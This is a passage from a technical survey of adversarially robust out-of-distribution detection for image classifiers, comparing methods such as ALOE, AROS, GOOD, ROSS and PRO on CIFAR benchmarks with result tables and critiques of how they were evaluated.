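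ZARND also did poorly when a whole dataset served as ID and a similar one as OOD. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, AUROC fell from 76.6% to 40.2% under PGD, and with the roles swapped, from 64.6% to 26.8%. With CIFAR-10 as ID, AUROC also fell from 84.3% to 48.8% on house numbers, even though they are far-OOD. The CIFAR-10 detector's AUROC stayed high under PGD only when the OOD data was MNIST (95.2%) or Fashion-MNIST (89.4%).

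The good results on Fashion-MNIST are hard to reconcile with those of Nern and colleagues, whose robust ImageNet encoder lost all its accuracy on that dataset. The tasks differ, and the attacks may also have been applied at different points. Nern and colleagues enlarged the images to 256 × 256 pixels, while Mirzaei and colleagues say they perturbed the "raw input images", which may mean before any enlargement. Fort's experiments showed that an attacker who can change only the small original image is much weaker.

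All the robustness figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, reduced the CIFAR-10 result from 62.4% to 60.6%. The perturbation budgets were 4/255 or 2/255, smaller than the usual 8/255.

### Ways around the limit

The overlap argument applies to whatever the head receives. A defender who can't change the encoder's weights can still change its input, add randomness, read more of its layers or add another network.

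Preprocessing the input amounts to building a new encoder. If a function $P$ cleans the image first, the head receives $\phi(P(x))$, and the relevant sets are those reachable through both steps. These can be smaller or larger than before. For example, rounding each colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 removes a change from 30 to 38, since both become 32, but it turns a change from 45 to 53 into one from 32 to 64. Xia and colleagues train a small denoiser to serve as $P$ and a second module that corrects the features afterwards.

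Randomness helps only if it is added before the encoder. A random choice made after the encoder can't separate two images with the same features, as the proof by Bhagoji and colleagues shows. If noise is added to the image before encoding, the head can combine the results from many noisy copies, as Stoica and colleagues do by taking a median. Two images that can have the same features on a single pass may still produce different collections of features over many passes.

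Reading earlier layers gives the head information that later layers discard. In a network where each layer depends only on the one before, two inputs that match exactly at one layer must match at every later layer, but they can still differ at earlier ones. A detector that reads several layers therefore receives identical features for two inputs only if they match at the earliest layer it reads. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes a detector of this kind and an attack based on the same reasoning. The attacker picks an image from another class whose first-layer representation is already close to the input's, then alters the input to match it at that layer. Early-layer features are also less informative about what a picture shows, which makes it harder for the head to separate ID from OOD. The defender also needs access to the encoder's internal layers.

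If a detector uses a second encoder alongside the original, the attacker has to produce a collision in both networks with the same pixel changes. If both are ordinary networks, robustness may improve only modestly, as it did for Fort's ensemble of two transformers. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) instead pairs a standard classifier with a separate network trained to tell ID from OOD images, with a mathematical guarantee that covers altered OOD images but not altered ID ones. The added network is small but needs training for each ID dataset.

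Retraining the main network addresses the encoder's lack of robustness directly, but the encoder can then no longer stay frozen. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trains a classifier to have guaranteed low confidence on and around OOD images, and reports almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis's detector, also depends on adversarially training the encoder.

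## What is gained by training the encoder itself for robust detection?

A defender who can train the encoder doesn't have to rely on its existing stability. The usual starting point is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on sample outliers, but it gave almost no protection when Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked it. A classifier trained this way learns to give low-confidence predictions on the exact outliers it sees, but not on slightly altered versions of them.

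### Attacking both kinds of image during training

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, fill this gap with a method called ALOE. It alters both the ID images and the outliers during training, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(\tilde x+\delta)\Big]$$

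Here $x$ is an ID image with label $y$, $\tilde x$ is an outlier, $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, and $\lambda=0.5$. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. PGD searches for the change to $x$ that most lowers the probability of $y$, and the network learns to predict $y$ despite it. The bracket in the second term is smallest when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With two classes, it is 0.69 for probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and 1.97 for (0.98, 0.02). PGD therefore searches for the change to $\tilde x$ that makes the network most confident, and training reduces that confidence. At test time, a standard score such as the maximum softmax probability detects outliers.

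Chen and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images, after removing any that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. They attacked the OOD score in both directions, using ten PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. The table shows results for a DenseNet (a convolutional network) with CIFAR-10 as ID, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training | Clean AUROC | AUROC under PGD, 1/255 | FPR95 under PGD, 1/255 |
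|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 10.3% | 100.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training on ID images only | 87.2% | 66.7% | 98.4% |
| The same, plus unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 88.9% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 54.0% |

Each ingredient helps, and under attack, altering the outliers raises AUROC by 13 points over using unaltered ones. The FPR95 results are less encouraging. At the usual threshold, the ALOE detector accepts 5% of unaltered OOD images but 54% of those altered with an eighth of the usual attack budget. At 4/255, its AUROC is 75.5% and it accepts 83% of OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, AUROC is only 61.2% at 1/255.

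### Which outliers should the network see?

The choice of training outliers matters more under attack, and Mirzaei and Mathis explain why with a one-dimensional example. Suppose, for instance, that ID inputs have features between 0 and 9, real OOD inputs start at 11, and an attacker can move any feature by 1. Any threshold between 9 and 11 separates the two groups without an attack, but only a threshold of exactly 10 works under attack, because the attacker can raise ID features as high as 10 and lower OOD features as far as 10.

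If the training outliers start at 11, adversarial training has to set the threshold at 10. If they start at 15, any threshold from 10 to 14 separates the training data perfectly, even under attack. A network with a threshold of 13 will then accept real OOD inputs with features between 11 and 14. Training outliers close to the ID data allow fewer such mistakes.

Three successors to ALOE mainly changed where the outliers come from. ATOM picks the most informative images from a large collection instead of random ones. ATD (Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2022) generates outliers with a generative adversarial network. RODEO uses CLIP and a diffusion model to synthesise varied outliers that still resemble the ID data in style and content.

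Mirzaei and Mathis reran all four methods with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. They attacked both ID and OOD images using PGD with 1,000 steps, ten random starts and a budget of 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-100 (OOD), clean | CIFAR-100, PGD | House numbers (OOD), clean | House numbers, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 83.5% | 26.6% |
| ATOM | 94.2% | 1.6% | 89.2% | 4.7% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 87.9% | 39.0% |
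| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 83.0% | 38.2% |

These scores are now mostly of historical interest, and they are much lower than those first published for the methods. ATOM's original tests altered only OOD images, so they didn't show that it could raise false alarms on altered ID images. ALOE's tests allowed only smaller alterations. ATD and RODEO were tested on a mixture of OOD datasets that included handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 and are easier to distinguish from it.

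### AROS: pulling attacked features back

AROS, the detector of Mirzaei and Mathis, needs no outlier images. It is built in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on ID images altered by ten-step PGD, then remove its last layer. What remains is a robust encoder.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with its own mean and covariance.
3. Draw random vectors from these Gaussians and keep only the unlikely ones. By default, a vector must be less likely than 99.9% of the real training features. The survivors serve as fake OOD features, in equal number to the ID ones.
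4. Pass real and fake features through a neural differential-equation layer, which lets each feature vector drift for a fixed time according to a learned rule.
5. Classify the result as ID or OOD with a two-class layer whose weight vectors are at right angles to each other. The probability of the OOD class is the OOD score.

Steps 4 and 5 form the detector head, and the head never sees an attacked image during training. Its robustness is supposed to come from the way the features drift. The layer starts from the encoder's features $z(0)$ and follows

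$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z)$$

until time $T=5$, where $h$ is a small trained network. A point with $h(z)=0$ does not move and is called an equilibrium. It is asymptotically stable if nearby points drift back to it.

Stable equilibria can help a detector by undoing small shifts in a feature, but they enlarge shifts that cross the boundary between ID and OOD. For example, the one-dimensional rule $h(z)=z-z^3$ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1, which here represent ID and OOD, and an unstable one at 0. If an attacker moves an ID feature from −1 to −0.2, the layer returns it to −0.9995 by time 5, and the attack fails. If the attacker moves it to 0.1 instead, the layer carries it to 0.998, and the attack succeeds.

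To get stable points in many dimensions, AROS uses the matrix $A$ of partial derivatives of $h$. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if all eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real parts, and this holds whenever the diagonal entries are negative and each outweighs the rest of its row. For example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues of about −3.6 and −1.4. The training loss rewards matrices of this kind:

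$$\ell_{\text{CE}}+\gamma_1\lVert h(z)\rVert_2+\gamma_2\exp\Big(\sum_i A_{ii}\Big)+\gamma_3\exp\Big(\sum_i\big(-|A_{ii}|+\sum_{j\ne i}|A_{ij}|\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the classification loss for ID against fake OOD. The $\gamma_1$ term makes the training features equilibria, the $\gamma_2$ term makes the diagonal negative, and the $\gamma_3$ term makes it dominant. (The published formula has a minus sign inside the $\gamma_2$ term, which would reward positive diagonal entries. The sign here matches the stated aim.)

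The accompanying theorem guarantees only that if every clean feature vector is an asymptotically stable equilibrium, perturbations below some size $\delta$ die out in the long run. It gives no value for $\delta$, so it doesn't guarantee that an attack with a budget of 8/255 moves the features by less than $\delta$. Training also uses no real OOD images, and nothing forces their features to be equilibria. AROS is therefore an empirical defence, to be judged by how well it withstands attacks.

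### How robust is AROS?

With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, Mirzaei and Mathis report a robust AUROC of 80.1% under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255. The best earlier method in their comparison, RODEO, reached 37.8%. With the datasets swapped, their method reaches 67.0% and RODEO 29.0%. With CIFAR-10 as ID, their method's AUROC is 78.9% under AutoAttack and 76.4% under an adaptive version of it. The table shows how AUROC changes with the budget.

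| Budget | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.2% | 74.3% |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 72.2% |
| 4/255 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 8/255 | 80.1% | 67.0% |
| 16/255 | 70.3% | 58.2% |

RODEO beats AROS when CIFAR-10 is ID and LSUN (photographs of rooms and other scenes) is OOD, with a robust AUROC of 85.1% against 82.4% at 8/255. AROS accepts 39% of CIFAR-100 images as ID at the usual threshold before any attack, and 45% under PGD. But it is the best of the nine methods tested on images with ordinary defects such as noise, blur or fog, with an average AUROC of 81.8% across 15 kinds of defect.

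The most surprising numbers come from removing one component at a time, again with CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD and PGD at 8/255.

| Version | Clean AUROC | AUROC under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| Random noise in place of the fake OOD features | 85.3% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary two-class layer | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary encoder, no adversarial training | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| Classification loss only, no stability terms | 81.4% | 17.6% |

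Removing adversarial training from the encoder lowers performance by 23 points, and removing the stability terms lowers it by 62. If that is right, the head matters more than the encoder. ZARND suggested the opposite, since changing its head made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Neither head in that experiment had stability training, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile.

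The 56.7% on an ordinary encoder is especially suspect. Feature collisions limit how well any head can perform, so this figure implies that an attacker can make at most 87% of ID–OOD pairs share the same features at 8/255. That is possible, but it would be remarkable for a network with no adversarial training.

The other explanation is a weak attack. By design, the layer's output barely responds to small changes in the features near a stable point. The gradient there may be a poor guide to the nearest boundary, so PGD can move in unhelpful directions. In a related setting, *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* warns that gradients on OOD images can vanish and make a fragile detector look robust. AutoAttack offers some reassurance because it includes a query-based attack that needs no gradients. A more direct test would skip the layer and pull an OOD image's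 features towards those of an ID image, as Adaloglou and colleagues did with CLIP. Mirzaei and Mathis report no such attack.

Some of the published tables also appear to contain copying errors. For ALOE and ATD, the LSUN results are identical to the decimal whether the ID dataset is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It seems sensible to treat 80.1% as an upper limit that a better attack might lower by a lot.

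### Is AROS a portable head?

Mirzaei and Mathis also fitted AROS to other encoders. All the encoders in the table went through adversarial training, some on CIFAR-10 itself and others on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Adversarially trained on | Clean AUROC | AUROC under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet (default) | CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| PreActResNet | CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 74.4% |
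| WideResNet | ImageNet | 91.2% | 75.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 94.3% | 71.6% |

(They list a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 as well, but 17 of its 18 results match those of a WideResNet with a different setting for the fake features, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake.)

The recipe works well with different robust encoders, including a transformer. Pretraining on ImageNet raises clean AUROC for each architecture but lowers the WideResNet's AUROC under attack by 5 points. The description mentions distilling knowledge from the pretrained network, so it is unclear whether those encoders stayed frozen.

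The fitted AROS head does not transfer between encoders, so the procedure must be repeated for each one, with new Gaussians, new fake features and a newly trained differential-equation layer. On one graphics card, generating the fake features and training the head took 15 hours for CIFAR-10 and 250 hours for ImageNet, whereas refitting a k-NN detector takes one pass over the reference images. Mirzaei and Mathis tried only one encoder without adversarial training, the ordinary WideResNet behind the 56.7% figure, so their results don't show whether AROS works on CLIP, DINOv2 or any other standard public encoder.

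### Guarantees for altered OOD images

Attacks can show that a detector is weak, but proving that it is strong requires bounding its score over every image the attacker could produce. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* introduces GOOD, a training method that bounds softmax confidence using interval bound propagation. This technique replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker can give it, then computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take.

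In a small example, an image has two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.1, so the pixels can range over [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. A hidden unit computes $2x_1-x_2$. Its lowest possible value is $0.8-0.3=0.5$ and its highest is $1.2-0.1=1.1$. If this unit is the logit of class 1 and the logit of class 2 is always 0.5, the first logit can exceed the second by at most 0.6, so the confidence in class 1 is at most $1/(1+e^{-0.6})\approx 65\%$. The second logit never exceeds the first, so the confidence in class 2 is at most 50%, and no attack within the budget can make this network more than 65% confident in either class.

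For a classifier with $K$ classes, GOOD computes an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on every logit difference $f_k-f_l$ across the whole range of altered images. The bound on confidence is then

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log\max_k p_k(x+\delta)\;\le\;\max_k\Big[-\log\sum_{l}e^{-u_{kl}}\Big]$$

In deep networks the bound is usually far too loose to be useful, because the method treats each unit as if it could reach its extreme value independently of the others. GOOD therefore includes the bound in its training objective, minimising the usual classification loss on ID images together with a loss based on the largest $u_{kl}$ on outliers. This pushes the network towards weights that make the bound tight and the confidence low.

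The certificate limits how confident the classifier can become about an altered OOD image, so it protects against missed detections. It does not cover ID images that an attacker has altered to look uncertain. An attacker could still make the detector reject a real stop sign without violating the guarantee.

The table gives results with CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD and a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). Only the OOD images are altered. The attack column uses a version of PGD with automatic step sizes and perturbations made on other models. ACET is an earlier method that trains on attacked outliers without computing a bound.

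| Training | Classification accuracy | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD, bound on 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, bound on all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The last two columns give lower and upper bounds on each detector's performance under the worst possible attack. The range is 42.3% to 48.2% for GOOD with the bound on 80% of outliers, and 0% to 74.5% for ACET. ACET may well be the more robust detector, but the bounds don't establish this, while GOOD's guarantee will hold against any future attack.

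A guaranteed AUROC of 54.2% is still barely better than guessing, and the training that achieved it lowered clean AUROC by 14 points compared with ordinary training. This is partly because the training outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes even after the CIFAR images themselves are removed. A network trained to have low confidence on everything near those pictures also has lower confidence on real ID images. Applying the bound only to the 80% of outliers for which it is easiest to satisfy avoids some of this loss.

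The guarantees are excellent when ID and OOD images differ more. With house numbers as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, GOOD guarantees an AUROC of 98.1% at a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. But with handwritten digits as ID and handwritten letters as OOD, the guaranteed AUROC is only 3.3% at a budget of 0.3, although the clean AUROC is 99.0%.

ProoD, the method of *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free*, gets a guarantee in the same direction by pairing the classifier with a separate detection network, so the classifier needs no retraining and keeps its predicted labels. In one experiment, the classifier was an existing robust ResNet-18 that classified 58.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at 8/255. Adding the detection network left its clean and robust accuracy unchanged and did not worsen OOD detection, whether or not the OOD images were attacked.

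This design is attractive for plug-and-play use because the added network takes the image itself as input rather than the classifier's features, so it can move to another classifier for the same ID classes without refitting. However, it doesn't use anything the large encoder has learned about the image. Protection against false alarms also has to come from the classifier, and in the experiment it came from a classifier already trained on attacked images.

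### SaGD and the question of what the attack targets

Another way to avoid using outlier images is to shape the ID features more carefully. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) trains an encoder to arrange ID images in two curved spaces at once. The encoder gathers each class around a central point on a sphere and pushes these points apart. It also pulls images of the same class together in a hyperbolic space, where distances grow quickly towards the edge and hierarchies fit naturally. The detector, SaGD, then uses the k-NN score.

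SaGD trains on images altered by Jitter, an attack that rescales the classifier's outputs and adds noise to its objective. Adversarial training tends to produce a jagged loss surface, where a tiny change in the weights can undo what the network has learned. To counter this, before each update SaGD finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss most and computes the gradient at those changed weights. This favours weights that still work well when changed slightly.

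With CIFAR-10 as ID, SaGD's average AUROC over six OOD datasets is 95.8% on clean images and 94.7% under ten-step PGD at 8/255. ATD reaches 94.2% and 79.6% in the same test. Taken at face value, these results would make SaGD far more robust than AROS.

The attacks were probably aimed at the classifier, however, and not at the OOD score. Li and colleagues used standard attacks from a software toolbox and don't describe changing their objective. Their results point the same way:

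- With CIFAR-100 as ID, SaGD does better under PGD (88.1%) than without an attack (87.3%). An attack on the OOD score should not improve detection.
- ATD's results under one of the five attacks are identical to its clean results.
- An undefended Mahalanobis detector keeps an AUROC of 73.6% under PGD at 8/255. When Chen and colleagues attacked the Mahalanobis score directly, it fell to 32.5% at 1/255 and to 1.1% at 4/255.

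SaGD's figures are evidence that its OOD score stays useful when someone attacks the classifier. This helps a system that should accept altered ID images, but the figures can't be compared with the robust AUROC of AROS.

Removing adversarial training from SaGD lowers average AUROC from 94.8% to 80.4%. Removing the search over weights lowers it only to 94.5%, but raises the share of OOD images accepted at the usual threshold from 28% to 32%. The choice of training attack matters most. When Li and colleagues replaced Jitter with PGD, AUROC on clean images dropped to 60.3%. A defence that depends this much on the attack used in training may not hold up against other attacks.

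### What retraining costs

The methods differ in what they ask of the defender as well as in what they protect.

| Method | Outlier images for training | Encoder | Direction of attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | yes, a very large collection | retrained | both |
| AROS | none | adversarially trained, then a new head | both |
| GOOD | yes, 50 million | trained with the bound | altered OOD images, guaranteed |
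| ProoD | yes | unchanged, with a second network added | altered OOD images, guaranteed |
| SaGD | none | retrained | both, but probably not tested on the score |

The loss of classification accuracy depends mostly on whether training alters the ID images. GOOD does not alter them and keeps 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as ordinary training. A classifier certified with interval bounds against altered ID images reaches only 71.2%, at a slightly smaller budget. An outlier has no correct label, so low confidence around it conflicts less with classification. ALOE alters both ID images and outliers and loses 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100, but Chen and colleagues measured this at a budget of 1/255, and larger budgets usually reduce accuracy more.

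Computing time is harder to compare. Ten-step PGD needs about ten extra forward and backward passes for every training image, so adversarial training takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training. Mirzaei and Mathis report 15 hours for this stage on CIFAR-10 and 180 hours on ImageNet, using a single graphics card. These figures look low for a network as large as their WideResNet. The training must be repeated for every new encoder and, for AROS in its default form, for every new ID dataset.

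Training with outlier images requires someone to find a suitable collection and remove every image that belongs to the ID classes. GOOD had trouble on CIFAR-10 because some of those images remained. For medical scans or factory parts, a broad collection of relevant outliers may not exist, which is a strong argument for using fake features instead, as AROS does.

For anyone hoping to use an off-the-shelf encoder, the biggest drawback of robust training is having to replace that encoder. A company might use one public model for image search, labelling and OOD detection. If it retrains the model, its stored feature vectors will no longer match the new encoder, and it must refit every classifier built on the old features. An encoder trained on attacked images from ten classes will also have lost, or never learned, much of what made the public model useful for other tasks. The company could keep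 the original for those tasks and run a second, robust encoder only for detection, but this roughly doubles the computation per image if the two are of similar size.

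## Can random noise and a median make a detector robust on a frozen encoder?

A defender who wants to keep a public encoder can leave its weights unchanged and alter the images it receives. ROSS, a detector by Stoica and colleagues, makes many noisy copies of an image, scores each copy on the unchanged network and takes the median. An attacker has to move about half of the scores to shift the median. ROSS needs no training or outlier images and works on top of an existing score.

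### How ROSS scores an image

Stoica and colleagues test ROSS with four base scores: maximum softmax probability (MSP), energy, GEN (a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities) and fDBD (an estimate of how far the features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries). They use the opposite of this report's usual sign, so a higher score means the image is more likely ID. Below, "confidence" means a score with this sign.

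ROSS works in four steps:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each.
2. Compute the base confidence of every copy.
3. Take the median $m$ of the 25 values and their median absolute deviation $d$, which is the median distance from $m$.
4. Combine the two into a final confidence:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(t,m)+\max(0,\,m-t)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\Big)$$

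The threshold $t$ is the median confidence that 95% of held-out ID images exceed, and $\lambda=0.05$ sets the size of the stability bonus. Suppose $t=0.6$. An image with $m=0.8$ and $d=0.01$ scores $0.6+0.2\times 6=1.8$, while a less stable image with the same median and $d=0.1$ scores 0.9. An image with $m=0.5$ scores 0.5 however stable it is.

The bonus is based on the idea that a network's outputs are erratic on OOD images, so noise should spread their scores more widely. Some far-OOD images get a low confidence that hardly changes under noise, and the threshold keeps them from receiving a bonus that would make them look normal.

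However, the bonus can't move an image across $t$. If $m$ is above $t$, the final confidence is too, and if $m$ is below $t$, the final confidence equals $m$. A system that accepts images above $t$ therefore makes the same decisions with ROSS as with the plain median, and the bonus only changes the order of the accepted images.

The table compares the two on unattacked images, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and six OOD datasets.

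| Base score | AUROC, median only | AUROC, ROSS | FPR95, median only | FPR95, ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.3% | 84.2% | 47.3% | 44.0% |
| Energy | 87.5% | 84.4% | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| GEN | 83.7% | 84.7% | 53.8% | 45.8% |
| fDBD | 86.8% | 86.6% | 40.1% | 40.3% |

The gains in FPR95 are puzzling, since the two methods should agree at the 95% threshold. The most likely explanation is that $t$, which comes from held-out images, accepts slightly more than 95% of the test images, so the measured threshold falls in the range where the bonus matters. Most of ROSS's effect comes from the noise and the median. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with GEN as the base score, the bonus makes almost no difference. Stability alone has an AUROC of 34% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet, so ID images there tend to be less stable than OOD ones.

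### Detectors that push the image in one direction

Two earlier detectors, ODIN and PRO, also perturb the image before scoring it, but they follow the gradient instead of using random noise. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which takes one small step that raises the softmax confidence:

$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\log\max_k p_k(x)$$

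ODIN also divides the logits by a large temperature, such as 1,000. Its input perturbation tends to raise confidence more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them. With CIFAR-10 as ID and cropped Tiny-ImageNet pictures as OOD, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a DenseNet.

PRO does the opposite. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, search for the lowest confidence $g$ near the image:

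$$g^*(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}g(x+\delta)$$

PRO approximates the minimum with a few gradient steps and keeps the lowest value, because a step that is too large can raise the confidence instead. The PRO paper attributes ODIN's weakness on near-OOD images to ID confidence often being close to its maximum already, so that ODIN mainly raises the confidence of the OOD images. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the paper reports an AUROC of 82.2% for ODIN, 87.2% for plain MSP, and 88.2% for PRO applied to MSP.

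PRO searches only for lower confidence, so it helps mostly against attacks that lower the confidence of ID images. Suppose an ID image has a confidence of 0.95 and an OOD image 0.80. An attacker reverses the ranking by lowering the ID image's confidence to 0.70. The attack has already used up most of the possible decrease, so PRO lowers that image only to 0.68, but it lowers the unaltered OOD image to 0.60, which restores the correct order. If the attacker instead raises the OOD image to 0.99, the image may end up in a region where confidence is high and flat. PRO then lowers it only to 0.98, while the ID image falls to 0.94, and the ranking stays wrong.

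PRO can't simply undo the second attack, because it searches too small an area. With GEN on CIFAR-10, Chen, Yeh and colleagues use five steps of 0.001 on normalised images. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can change each colour value by 0.031 before normalisation, which makes the change larger.

The results of Stoica and colleagues fit this account. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, adding PRO to fDBD raises AUROC from 32.9% to 38.8% when the attacker lowers the confidence of ID images, but reduces it from 30.4% to 28.4% when the attacker raises the confidence of OOD images. ODIN has an AUROC of 27.8% under the first attack and 31.4% under the second, compared with 32.4% and 21.8% for MSP. (The paper's prose gives ODIN's two figures the other way round, but the order in its table fits ODIN's mechanism.)

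### How much robustness does ROSS add?

The main test uses 40 steps of PGD to alter either the ID images or the OOD images. The table gives AUROC at 8/255, averaged over the OOD datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ID altered | CIFAR-10, OOD altered | CIFAR-100, ID altered | CIFAR-100, OOD altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 27.9% | 3.8% | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| ODIN | 24.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| fDBD | 35.5% | 17.9% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
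| PRO-fDBD | 54.1% | 19.6% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| ROSS-MSP | 52.3% | 52.7% | 38.0% | 37.5% |
| ROSS-energy | 57.0% | 51.2% | 43.8% | 43.9% |
| ROSS-GEN | 56.9% | 54.3% | 43.7% | 43.9% |
| ROSS-fDBD | 59.1% | 58.8% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

ROSS is much more balanced than PRO, and on CIFAR-10 it raises fDBD's AUROC against altered OOD images by 41 points, to 59%, which is still close to guessing. At the usual threshold, ROSS-fDBD accepts 82% of these images. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS has an AUROC below 50% in both directions. ROSS does better at smaller attack budgets, reaching about 74% on CIFAR-10 and 57–58% on CIFAR-100 at 4/255.

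These figures are also for attacks that alter only one kind of image at a time. ROSS-fDBD has a clean AUROC of 86.6% and loses about 28 points under each attack. If the two losses added up, an attacker who altered both kinds would reduce its AUROC to about 31%. Stoica and colleagues do not report the true figure, which could be higher or lower.

The noise level sets the balance between clean performance and robustness. The table shows the AUROC of ROSS-GEN on CIFAR-10.

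| Noise | No attack | 4/255, ID altered | 4/255, OOD altered | 8/255, ID altered | 8/255, OOD altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 66.0% | 55.7% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

At a noise level of 0.25, attacks have little effect because the detector barely works even without them. Stoica and colleagues choose 0.1 and describe the sacrifice on clean images as minimal. Compared with 0.025, though, a level of 0.1 lowers clean AUROC by 6.5 points and raises the share of OOD images accepted at the usual threshold from 32% to 46%. The loss is larger on CIFAR-100, where ROSS-GEN has a clean AUROC of 69.8%, while Chen, Yeh and colleagues report 80.2% for plain GEN on the same benchmark.

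The extra computing time for ROSS looks modest. On one graphics card, MSP takes 9.6 milliseconds per CIFAR image and ROSS takes 11.4, because the card processes all 25 copies at once. That probably depends on the images and the network being small. A large encoder can fill the card with far fewer images, and ROSS would then take close to 25 times as long as a single pass.

### The median-smoothing guarantee

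Median smoothing can come with a mathematical guarantee. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, developed it for object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around objects. Let $q_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy scores of image $x$ falls, so that the median $m(x)$ is $q_{0.5}(x)$. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, any change $\delta$ with a Euclidean length below $r$ leaves the median within these limits:

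$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;m(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

Chiang and colleagues used $\sigma=0.25$ and $r=0.36$, which gives $r/\sigma=1.44$ and $\Phi(1.44)=0.925$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The median after an attack therefore lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the noisy scores before the attack.

The proof relies on how much the clouds of noisy images before and after the attack overlap. Let $y$ be the 92.5th percentile of the scores before the attack, so 92.5% of the noisy copies score at most $y$. Moving the centre of the cloud by 0.36 can reduce that share, but never below 50%, so the new median is still at most $y$. The lower limit follows in the same way.

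A mean has no comparable guarantee for scores with no fixed maximum, such as energy. An attacker might move the mean as far as they like by making a few noisy copies score extremely high, but this would barely change the median.

The guarantee depends on the ratio of the attack's Euclidean length to the noise level. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by $\varepsilon$ gives a length of $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon\approx 55.4\,\varepsilon$. The table applies this to ROSS, which uses a noise level of 0.1.

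| Per-pixel budget | Euclidean length | Length divided by noise | Share of noisy scores above the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 14% |
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 1.5% |
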